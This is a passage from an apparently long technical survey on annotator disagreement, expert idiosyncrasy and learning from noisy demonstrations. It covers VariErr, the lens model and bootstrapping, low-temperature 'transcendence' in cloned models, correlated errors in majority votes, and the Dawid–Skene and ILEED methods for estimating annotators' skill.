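In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated language models' responses on mental health. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating was 0.269, which means that about 27% of the variance reflected differences between responses that the raters agreed on. That 27% would include any bias all three shared. Reliability was lowest, at 0.087, for how well responses handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers. When one psychiatrist scored a response high here, the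 others tended to score it low. The paper attributes these disagreements to different clinical frameworks, which would make them stable pattern noise. With only three raters, it is hard to say how common each framework is among psychiatrists.

Having few raters also limits how much extra data can help. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed a benchmark for emotional text in which three annotators rated 290 items. The annotators' general tendencies accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, and their reactions to particular items for another 22.9%. Removing any one annotator could change which model came first. The benchmark would need 27 annotators to rank the models with a conventional level of reliability (0.8). With only three, no number of additional items would be enough, because the same three people's preferences would affect every new rating. Similarly, a thousand more demonstrations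 from one expert should do little to show which of that expert's habits other experts share.

### Telling errors from legitimate variation

Measuring disagreement does not show whether it is a problem. An annotator who disagrees may have clicked the wrong button or read an ambiguous sentence in a different but reasonable way. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) tried to distinguish these cases by asking annotators for their reasons and later asking whether those reasons still made sense.

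Four annotators, one of the study's researchers and the rest master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, chosen because people had already disagreed about them. They gave each pair one or more of the labels "follows", "contradicts" or "neither", and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it still accept their own explanation.

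In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and all four annotators later accepted their explanations. One chose "follows", but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. Another chose "contradicts" because 5 cents is not $5, but then rejected that reasoning even though two colleagues accepted it. This left "neither" as the only label still supported by the annotators who chose it.

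Of the 878 labels (counting each label once per item), 129, or 15%, turned out to be errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. We would expect some increase when people withdraw labels, but the items still had 1.5 accepted labels on average. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement reached 0.69, with 1.28 labels per item. Errors therefore explain part of the disagreement in this dataset, but much of it remained after annotators reconsidered their labels.

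Rarity is a useful but imperfect sign of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Among the 100 most suspicious labels, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Deleting all 100 would have discarded 58 labels that an annotator still defended on a second look.

This method works best for random errors. It can easily miss a personal habit, because someone who reasoned badly the first time may reason the same way again. Requiring colleagues' approval helps catch personal habits, but not a mistake that all four make. Since the annotators saw each other's explanations in the second round, some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them, rather than because they had made a slip.

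Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgments with a model much like the one used for the doctors' table. They estimated how much the chance of accepting an explanation depended on the item, the judge, the explanation's writer, and the pairing of writer and judge. On the model's log-odds scale, the standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairings and 0.13 for writers. They conclude that stable differences in how annotators interpret the items describe the data better than a single correct label per item does.

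The large figure for judges is weak support for this conclusion. A judge who accepts explanations more readily than the others would produce it even if they all read the sentences the same way. The figure for pairings is more relevant because it means some people consistently accept each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict. But there were only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues note that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common, or because they share expertise the others lack. Consistent disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but one side may still be wrong.

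### Modelling each annotator

A model can also learn the differences between annotators directly if the data identify who gave each label. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept every label as a separate training example and gave the model two extra inputs. An *annotator embedding* is a list of numbers for each annotator, adjusted during training to help predict that person's labels. An *annotation embedding* summarises the labels that the person gave to other examples. The model computes the weight of each input from the text, so an annotator's tendencies can matter more for some sentences than for others.

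They tested this on eight datasets, five of which had more than 50 annotators. The table shows results on those five for BERT, the language model Geva and colleagues also used. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicted a particular annotator's label.

| Dataset | Text only | Best result with embeddings | Text only, new annotators | Best result with embeddings, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
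| Sentiment | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 74.2% |

The embeddings helped on all five datasets, most on sentiment, but only for annotators whose labels the model had trained on. That is what one would expect if the embeddings had captured personal tendencies rather than a better understanding of the text. Adding only the annotator's ID to the text lowered accuracy on all five. An ID had helped in Geva and colleagues' experiments, but there the annotators had written the examples themselves.

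Careless labels count as much as thoughtful ones on this test, so higher accuracy does not mean better judgment. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell mistakes from differences of opinion, and they rely on each dataset's own quality checks to limit mistakes. The embeddings offer a way to separate each annotator's personal tendencies from what the annotators have in common, but a bias they all share would still end up in the common part.

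Once a model can predict individual people's judgments, someone has to decide whose judgments count. In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label a new text. A developer chooses the make-up of a "jury" of annotators, and the system combines their predicted labels. This makes the choice of whose judgment to follow explicit, whereas in an ordinary majority vote it depends on who happened to label the data. But the developer is still choosing among people, and if the chosen experts share a blind spot, their combined label will be wrong too.

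### Merging labels or keeping the spread

Dataset builders usually merge several people's labels into one before training, often by majority vote. Critics want to keep the individual labels, or at least their proportions.

The argument for merging experts' judgments is strongest where similar cases ought to get the same answer. In an example from the Los Angeles Review of Books, two offenders both deserve five years in prison, but one gets three and the other seven. The average sentence is right, but both offenders have been wronged. A model trained on the judges' full range of sentences and sampled at temperature 1 would reproduce this random variation, while a model that always gave the average would sentence both offenders to five years.

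Critics reply that merging assumes a single right answer where there may be none. Deng and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where white annotators may see nothing wrong with terms that Black or Asian annotators find offensive. If white annotators are the majority, the merged label marks the text as harmless, and a model trained on that label gets no information about the objections. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly argue that a benchmark with a single official answer per case cannot distinguish a model that is plainly wrong from one whose answer matches that of a minority of physicians.

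The choice of labels can also change test scores. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) asked several people everyday questions that were supposed to have obvious answers, such as whether "He drinks milk" is plausible. Noise in the labels shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%.

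Keeping the full range of expert answers means keeping their mistakes too. In VariErr, a model would be trained on the 15% of labels that none of the annotators who chose them would still defend. Keeping the full range also treats every consistent difference between experts as a legitimate point of view, although some are just bad habits.

Chew and colleagues recommend merging the labels and clarifying the items if most of the variation comes from some items being hard for everyone, and preserving the differences if it comes mainly from particular annotators and pairings. This is a sensible first check, but the source of the variation is not enough to decide how to treat it. Doctors may disagree in stable, personal ways about whether a patient has an embolism, but the patient either has a clot or doesn't, so their disagreement is a useful measure of uncertainty and doesn't mean that each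 doctor is right. For humour, the same pattern could simply reflect different tastes. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the standard for the task, which the labels do not contain.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that averaging labels removes noise but not the biases the judges share, and keeping every label doesn't help with those biases when no expert dissented. For other kinds of idiosyncrasy, it is safer to store each label with the labeler's ID and to have people judge some cases twice. Developers can merge the labels later, but they cannot recover individual judgments from a dataset that kept only the majority's answer.

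## Removing random error from one expert or many

Random error should be the easiest kind of idiosyncrasy to remove, because it leaves no stable pattern to learn. Psychologists found a way to remove it long before anyone trained neural networks on demonstrations. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist has learned from years of calls, but also gets bored, tired and distracted, and might rate the same caller differently on another day. Goldberg asked whether the psychologist's strategy could be separated from this unreliability without knowing which callers went on to attempt suicide.

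### Replacing an expert with a formula

The method fits a formula to the expert's own judgments. Suppose a clinician rates several hundred patients, and the records hold the same few measurements, or *cues*, for each patient. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that best matches the clinician's ratings, called the *model of the judge*. It always gives the same answer for the same cues, so it has none of the clinician's random error, and fitting it requires no outcome data. Psychologists call the method *bootstrapping* (statisticians use the same word for something else). It amounts to behavioural cloning with a linear policy.

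The formula can also lose something. A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "a high score on this scale matters only when that other score is low", and it ignores anything the clinician noticed that isn't among the cues. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the *lens model equation*, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that people judge the world through cues, as if through a lens:

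$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every letter stands for a correlation. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) explains the terms with a study in which doctors examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe the disease was. The outcome was how many months each patient survived.

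- *r_a*, achievement, is the correlation between the doctor's judgments and the outcome.
- *R_e*, predictability, is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- *R_s*, consistency, is the correlation between the doctor's judgments and the model of the doctor.
- *G*, linear knowledge, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the doctor gives the cues the right relative weights.
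- *C*, non-linear knowledge, is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgments that the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the doctor makes good use of combinations of cues, or of information outside them.

The equation follows from splitting both the outcome and the judgments into a part explained by a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. Regression guarantees that neither remainder correlates with the cues. The judgments can therefore match the outcome only because the explained parts agree (the first term) or because the remainders do (the second).

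Replacing the judge with the model sets R_s to 1. The second term disappears, and the model's correlation with the outcome is r_m = G·R_e. Subtracting the judge's achievement gives the model's advantage:

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the model's gain from applying the judge's weights consistently, and the second is its loss from discarding the judge's non-linear knowledge. The model is more accurate than the judge when the gain exceeds the loss. If a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome perfectly (R_e = 1), the loss is zero, and the model outperforms any judge who has some valid knowledge and is less than perfectly consistent. As R_s approaches 1, the judge's predictions and the model's become the same.

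R_s can fall below 1 because of random error, but it is also below 1 for a doctor who follows a non-linear rule perfectly every time. A linear model of a judge can therefore discard skill along with random error.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their average

Goldberg tested the method on ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-point scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's results on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Every patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Many clinicians believed that telling the two apart depended on complicated patterns among the 11 MMPI scores, so the task should have been hard for a weighted sum.

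Goldberg built a model of each psychologist. He also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient and built a model of the average. The gain and the loss in the table come from putting his figures into the formula above.

| | Judge's correlation with diagnosis | Model's correlation with diagnosis | R_s | C | Gain from consistency | Loss of non-linear knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
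| Average of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The typical model did slightly better than the typical psychologist. Of the 29 models, 86% beat the psychologist they came from, and no psychologist beat their model by much. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the remaining patients, it still beat the psychologist 72% of the time. The result varied between the seven hospitals and clinics that supplied the patients. In one sample of 181 patients, the typical psychologist did better, scoring 0.20 to the typical model's 0.13.

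Modelling stopped helping once Goldberg averaged the psychologists' ratings, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so R_s rose from 0.77 to 0.89 and the gain from consistency fell by about half. C also rose. The part of one psychologist's ratings that the weighted sum doesn't explain is largely random error, which hides any valid use of patterns. Averaging cancels this error but keeps the patterns that several psychologists recognise, which the linear model then leaves out.

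The four correlations also show roughly how much each kind of idiosyncrasy reduced accuracy. The typical model (0.31) did better than the typical psychologist (0.28) because it removes one person's inconsistency. The model of the average (0.33) also cancels differences in how individual psychologists weighted the scores. Yet the best possible weighted sum of the same scores reached 0.46. Since 29 people's personal preferences should mostly cancel, much of the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 probably reflects weights that the psychologists as a group got wrong, which neither modelling nor averaging can correct. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about some piece of information, a simulation of them will misuse it too.

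Averaging takes a lot of expert time, since all 29 psychologists have to rate every patient. A model of the average requires their time only once, and it was still more accurate than the typical psychologist, so Goldberg suggests using it where experts' time is scarce.

### How much consistency is worth

Later reviews found that models of judges usually beat the judges, though often only slightly. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of those people. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent, and when they were novices.

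The models had a smaller advantage when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those tasks, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied the cues, which suggests that the judges used information the researchers had left out. Many laboratory papers gave no value for C, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. They think this probably explains why models looked better in the laboratory than in the field.

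Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only studies in which judges received no feedback, because they consider that closer to working life. Across 35 studies, 52 tasks and 1,110 models, replacing the judge with the model raised the correlation with the outcome by an average of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The model did better on 42 of the 52 tasks.

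The average gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. Experts may gain less because they have less random error to remove, and Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts apply their strategies more consistently. However, when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, the gain was larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). Only one of the studies compared experts and novices on the same tasks. Removing one person's inconsistency from real expert demonstrations probably helps, but nobody has a firm estimate of how much.

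### Random weights do almost as well

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that these results show only that a formula beats a person, not that the model extracts an expert's knowledge and leaves the noise behind. Showing that the expert's own weights matter would require the model of the expert to beat a formula with other weights.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had made that comparison in 1974. For each of five datasets, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. They put all the cues on a common scale and gave each weight a sensible sign, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows each method's correlation with the outcome, averaged over the judges or the random formulas.

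| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
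| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as models of the judges, and equal weights beat those models in all five cases. This is because changing the weights has little effect on a weighted sum's predictions, provided the signs stay the same. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because a wide range of weights comes close to the best result.

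This weakens the claim that modelling a judge recovers a finely tuned strategy. In these studies, the differences between a judge's weights and equal weights seem to have been mostly idiosyncrasy. The experts could still have had useful knowledge, because someone had to choose the cues and know whether each one predicted a higher or lower outcome. Dawes argues that experts are good at this but much worse at combining the information.

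In the Hodgkin's disease study, the pathologists' overall judgments of severity had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived. A model of a pathologist's overall judgments was no better than the pathologist, because applying a strategy more consistently doesn't help if the strategy itself doesn't predict survival. Yet the features that the same pathologists had recorded from the slides did predict survival when a regression combined them. The pathologists' skill was in the features they recorded, and survival data was needed to work out how to combine them.

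The form of the model matters too. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Dawes mentions this as the only published exception he knew of to the success of bootstrapping. Some of the financial ratios in the data had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Libby's models had apparently done worse because a weighted sum fit the raw ratios poorly.

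### Low temperature as a vote

A weighted sum removes random error because it is too rigid to reproduce it. A large neural network trained by behavioural cloning can reproduce these errors, because it learns how often the experts take each action, including their slips. Any correction therefore has to come when the system chooses an action. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when low-temperature sampling is enough to make a cloned model better than every expert it learned from.

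They first show that cloning alone can't do this in their setting. Suppose k experts supply the data, each equally likely to handle any given case. The cloned policy then gives each action the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. A policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by these probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

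Here f_i is expert i's policy, f̄ is the cloned policy and R is expected reward. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a model sampled at temperature 1 can do no better than the best expert.

Lowering the temperature breaks this link. For example, two chess players might face a position with one good move and two tempting blunders. Both play the good move 40% of the time, but otherwise Player A plays the first blunder and Player B plays the second. A policy cloned from both gives the good move a 40% probability and each blunder 30%, so at temperature 1 it does no better than either player. It plays the good move 47% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 90% at 0.1, and this rate approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

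Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but each vote is a move that a player actually made, and the winner needs only more votes than any other move, not more than half. Counting only each player's most frequent move would never select the good one, because here each of those moves is a blunder.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at some low temperature will beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely action would. Their proof uses the fact that the policy's reward approaches the reward for always choosing the most likely action as the temperature falls towards zero. If that limit is above the best expert's reward, the policy's reward at every low enough temperature is too.

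They then give two cases where the condition holds. In one, a single expert usually makes the best choice but sometimes picks at random from all the options. With four options and random picks 60% of the time, the expert chooses the right one with probability 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 55% and each wrong one 15% of the time, so the most likely action is always the right one.

In the other case, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else. With ten experts, ten equally common areas and four options, each expert is right 32.5% of the time overall. In any area, the right answer makes up 32.5% of the pooled data and each wrong answer makes up 22.5%. A model that always picks the most likely answer is therefore right every time, even though nine of the ten experts are guessing in that area. Both proofs depend on guesses falling evenly across the options, because if the guessers all favoured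 the same wrong answer, the model would pick it.

### Chess players who beat their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on games from Lichess, which also supplied the Maia project's data. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1500. The networks received the moves as text, without a picture of the board, the rules or any ratings. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

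At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The uneven gains fit the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but lose games through occasional blunders that other players in the same position would avoid.

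Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its players were too alike. They say that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If stronger players' remaining errors come from things that none of them understand, fewer of those errors cancel out. They measured how much the players' moves varied in common positions, and the variety did fall as the rating cap rose.

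That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The measure covers only positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and three networks are a small sample. Nobody varied the mix of players while keeping their strength the same. All three networks were also the same size and played without the board position as input, so about 1500 may have been the highest rating such a network could reach.

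Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results cautiously. The results show a model removing errors, but provide no evidence that low temperature produces ideas none of the experts could have had.

### Combining specialists

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two ways for a model to surpass its sources besides cancelling errors, which it calls *skill denoising*. The model can follow different experts on different subjects (*skill selection*) or combine facts that no single expert knew together (*skill generalization*).

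They tested all three on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs, then had it complete facts such as where someone died. Because the world was fictional, the model could not have learned the answers elsewhere.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and believed a random falsehood in place of each of the others. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right. It answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Choosing the most likely answer worked even with such inaccurate experts because their errors were scattered among many possible wrong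 answers. About 20 of the 100 experts agreed on the right answer to a question, while few agreed on any one wrong answer.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share the same misconception, so they turned to selection, in which experts write more about some subjects than others. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each scores 60%. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that copies them at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% on both subjects. It surpasses both experts without a lower temperature, which the earlier proof doesn't rule out because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to handle every case.

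Abreu and colleagues state the requirement for two experts, a and b, as a theorem. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected rewards on a question x (this r_a is unrelated to the one in the lens model), and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be the shares of the training data on x that each supplies. If the model is to beat both experts at temperature 1, then on average over the test questions

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

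The theorem means that the model can beat both experts only if the better expert on a question tends to supply more of the data on it. On any question, the model's reward is the average of the two experts' rewards, weighted by their shares of the data. The model therefore beats a only if the average of g(b|x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x)) over questions is positive, and beats b only if the average of g(a|x)(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) is positive. Adding these two conditions proves the theorem.

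For the lawyer and the cryptographer, the expression equals 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. However, a positive value is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better than b and writes more than b on every question, the expression is positive, but mixing in b's work can only make the model worse than a.

In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strongly the experts kept to areas they knew. Accuracy rose the more closely they kept to those areas, and with enough experts it became nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. But the method, as described, corrupts each expert's facts separately, so the experiment is clearer evidence of selection among specialists than of recovery from a misconception that the non-experts share.

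Real demonstrations don't always meet the condition. Records from a hospital that sends heart patients to cardiologists do, but records from an emergency department that gives each patient to whichever doctor is free do not. On the internet, the people who write most about a subject aren't always the ones who know it best.

Generalization is harder, as when one expert knows who wrote a film, another knows which award that writer won, and the model must name the award given only the film. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. It recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed areas of expertise, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the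 model write down the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60%, because each step then needed only a fact that some expert had supplied.

They assume that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, and use this to explain why such combining can emerge. A model can memorise every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and a general procedure for chaining them. Chaining becomes simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity of the procedure. This argument concerns what experts know collectively and is little help with idiosyncrasy. The experts in this experiment made no mistakes, so the model had nothing to filter out.

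### When the majority has the same habit

Voting relies on errors that point in different directions. Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

Now suppose the experts share a bad habit, like the emergency doctors' neglect of prostate cancer, that affects 30% of the questions. Each expert is right only 20% of the time on those questions and 77% of the time on the rest, so each is still right about 60% of the time overall. Apart from the shared habit, their errors are independent.

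| | One expert | Vote of five | Vote of a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared habit | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| Shared habit, all questions | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| Shared habit, affected questions | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Shared habit, other questions | 77% | 92% | 100% |

The vote still raises overall accuracy, to 66%, so a developer who checked only the total would think it had worked. But on the affected questions accuracy falls from 20% to 6%, because the vote removes the few correct answers as if they were random errors. Adding experts makes this worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that in very large votes the majority is wrong on exactly those cases where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

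The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group with correlated votes is equivalent to. If every pair of voters has a correlation of γ, then n voters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the example above the correlation is about 0.28, so a group of these experts, however large, is equivalent to at most three or four independent ones.

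Low-temperature sampling has the same weakness. A model cloned from these experts answers 20% of the affected questions correctly at temperature 1, 6% at 0.5, and none as the temperature approaches zero. At low temperatures, it would apply the experts' habit more reliably than any of them do.

A low temperature can also remove skill that looks like random error. In the earlier example, the doctor scanned patients who were coughing blood, but the records did not show who had the symptom, so the cloned policy scanned one in ten patients at random. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy scans nobody.

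Research on group decisions has long recognised the problem of correlated errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) says that for majority voting to help, each person must do better than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated. It also notes that simple majority voting is surprisingly hard to beat when both conditions hold. When they don't, changing the number of votes needed for a decision can reduce the damage. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) chooses this number for votes from 28 language models according to how serious each kind of mistake is. Even so, correlated errors leave some mistakes that a larger committee can't remove.

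A majority vote among language models can fail this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best single model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. Weak models could have caused some of that shortfall, but the errors were also far from independent, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but doing better than the vote would require some way of telling which model to trust on which question.

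## Estimating demonstrators' skill and selecting demonstrations

A majority vote counts every expert equally, so several mediocre doctors can outvote an excellent one. Giving better experts more weight would help, but most collections of demonstrations lack test scores or outcomes to show who they are. The pattern of agreement between experts provides some of this information.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

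In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate annotators' error rates and the true labels together. The Dawid–Skene method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's choice. It compares each annotator's labels with that guess to estimate how often the annotator gives each label for each true answer. Then it re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to annotators who look more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this kind of alternation *expectation–maximisation*, or EM.

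Rates of agreement reveal accuracy under some assumptions. Suppose Doctors A, B and C judge whether scans show a clot. Their errors are independent, and each doctor is equally accurate on scans with and without a clot. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

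Say A and B agree on 74% of scans, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The differences between agreement and disagreement are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and

$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

Weighting judgments by these estimates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose half of all scans show a clot, and A sees one where B and C do not. A's judgment gives odds of 9 to 1 for a clot. B's and C's give odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 against, or 6 to 1 together. The odds of a clot are therefore 9 to 6, a probability of 60%, although the majority sees none. Over many scans, the majority would be right 87.6% of the time and the weighted verdict 90%.

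The method can't determine from agreement alone whether the doctors are usually right or usually wrong, because 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8. The doctors would agree exactly as often if they were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so the analyst has to assume that they generally do better than chance.

The more serious weakness is the assumption of independent errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C, who trained together, always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. B and C each agree with A on 66% of scans, so the formula rates B and C as perfect and A as right only 66% of the time. Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can detect one annotator's habit of seeing too many clots, but not a habit that most of the annotators share.

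### Skill that depends on the situation

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, adapted this idea to policies. They point out that imitation is harder than labelling because demonstrators may never face the same situations, each action affects what happens next, and more than one action may be right. Their method, ILEED, requires a record of who gave each demonstration but no prior information about their skill.

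ILEED describes each situation s by a short list of numbers f(s), the *state embedding*, which represents how much various skills matter there. Another list, ωᵢ, the *demonstrator embedding*, represents how strong demonstrator i is in each skill. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into an expertise level between 0 and 1:

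$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

The model then assumes that a demonstrator mixes the best policy π* with random guessing. With |A| available actions,

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

For example, a doctor seeing a breathless patient might order the blood test, scan at once, treat for heart failure or send the patient home. Suppose the state embedding is (2, 0.5). A strong doctor with embedding (1, 0.4) scores 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, so ρ is 0.9. A weak doctor with embedding (−1, 1.2) scores −1.4, so ρ is 0.2.

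If the best policy always orders the blood test here, the strong doctor orders it with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 92.5% and takes each of the other actions 2.5% of the time. The weak doctor orders it with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 40% and takes each of the others 20% of the time. Behavioural cloning on equal amounts of data from both would learn to order the blood test only 66% of the time.

ILEED starts with none of these numbers. It adjusts the policy and both kinds of embedding together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the mixture. Each recorded action pushes the policy in the same direction as in behavioural cloning, but with a weight:

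$$w = \frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\rho_i(s))/|A|}$$

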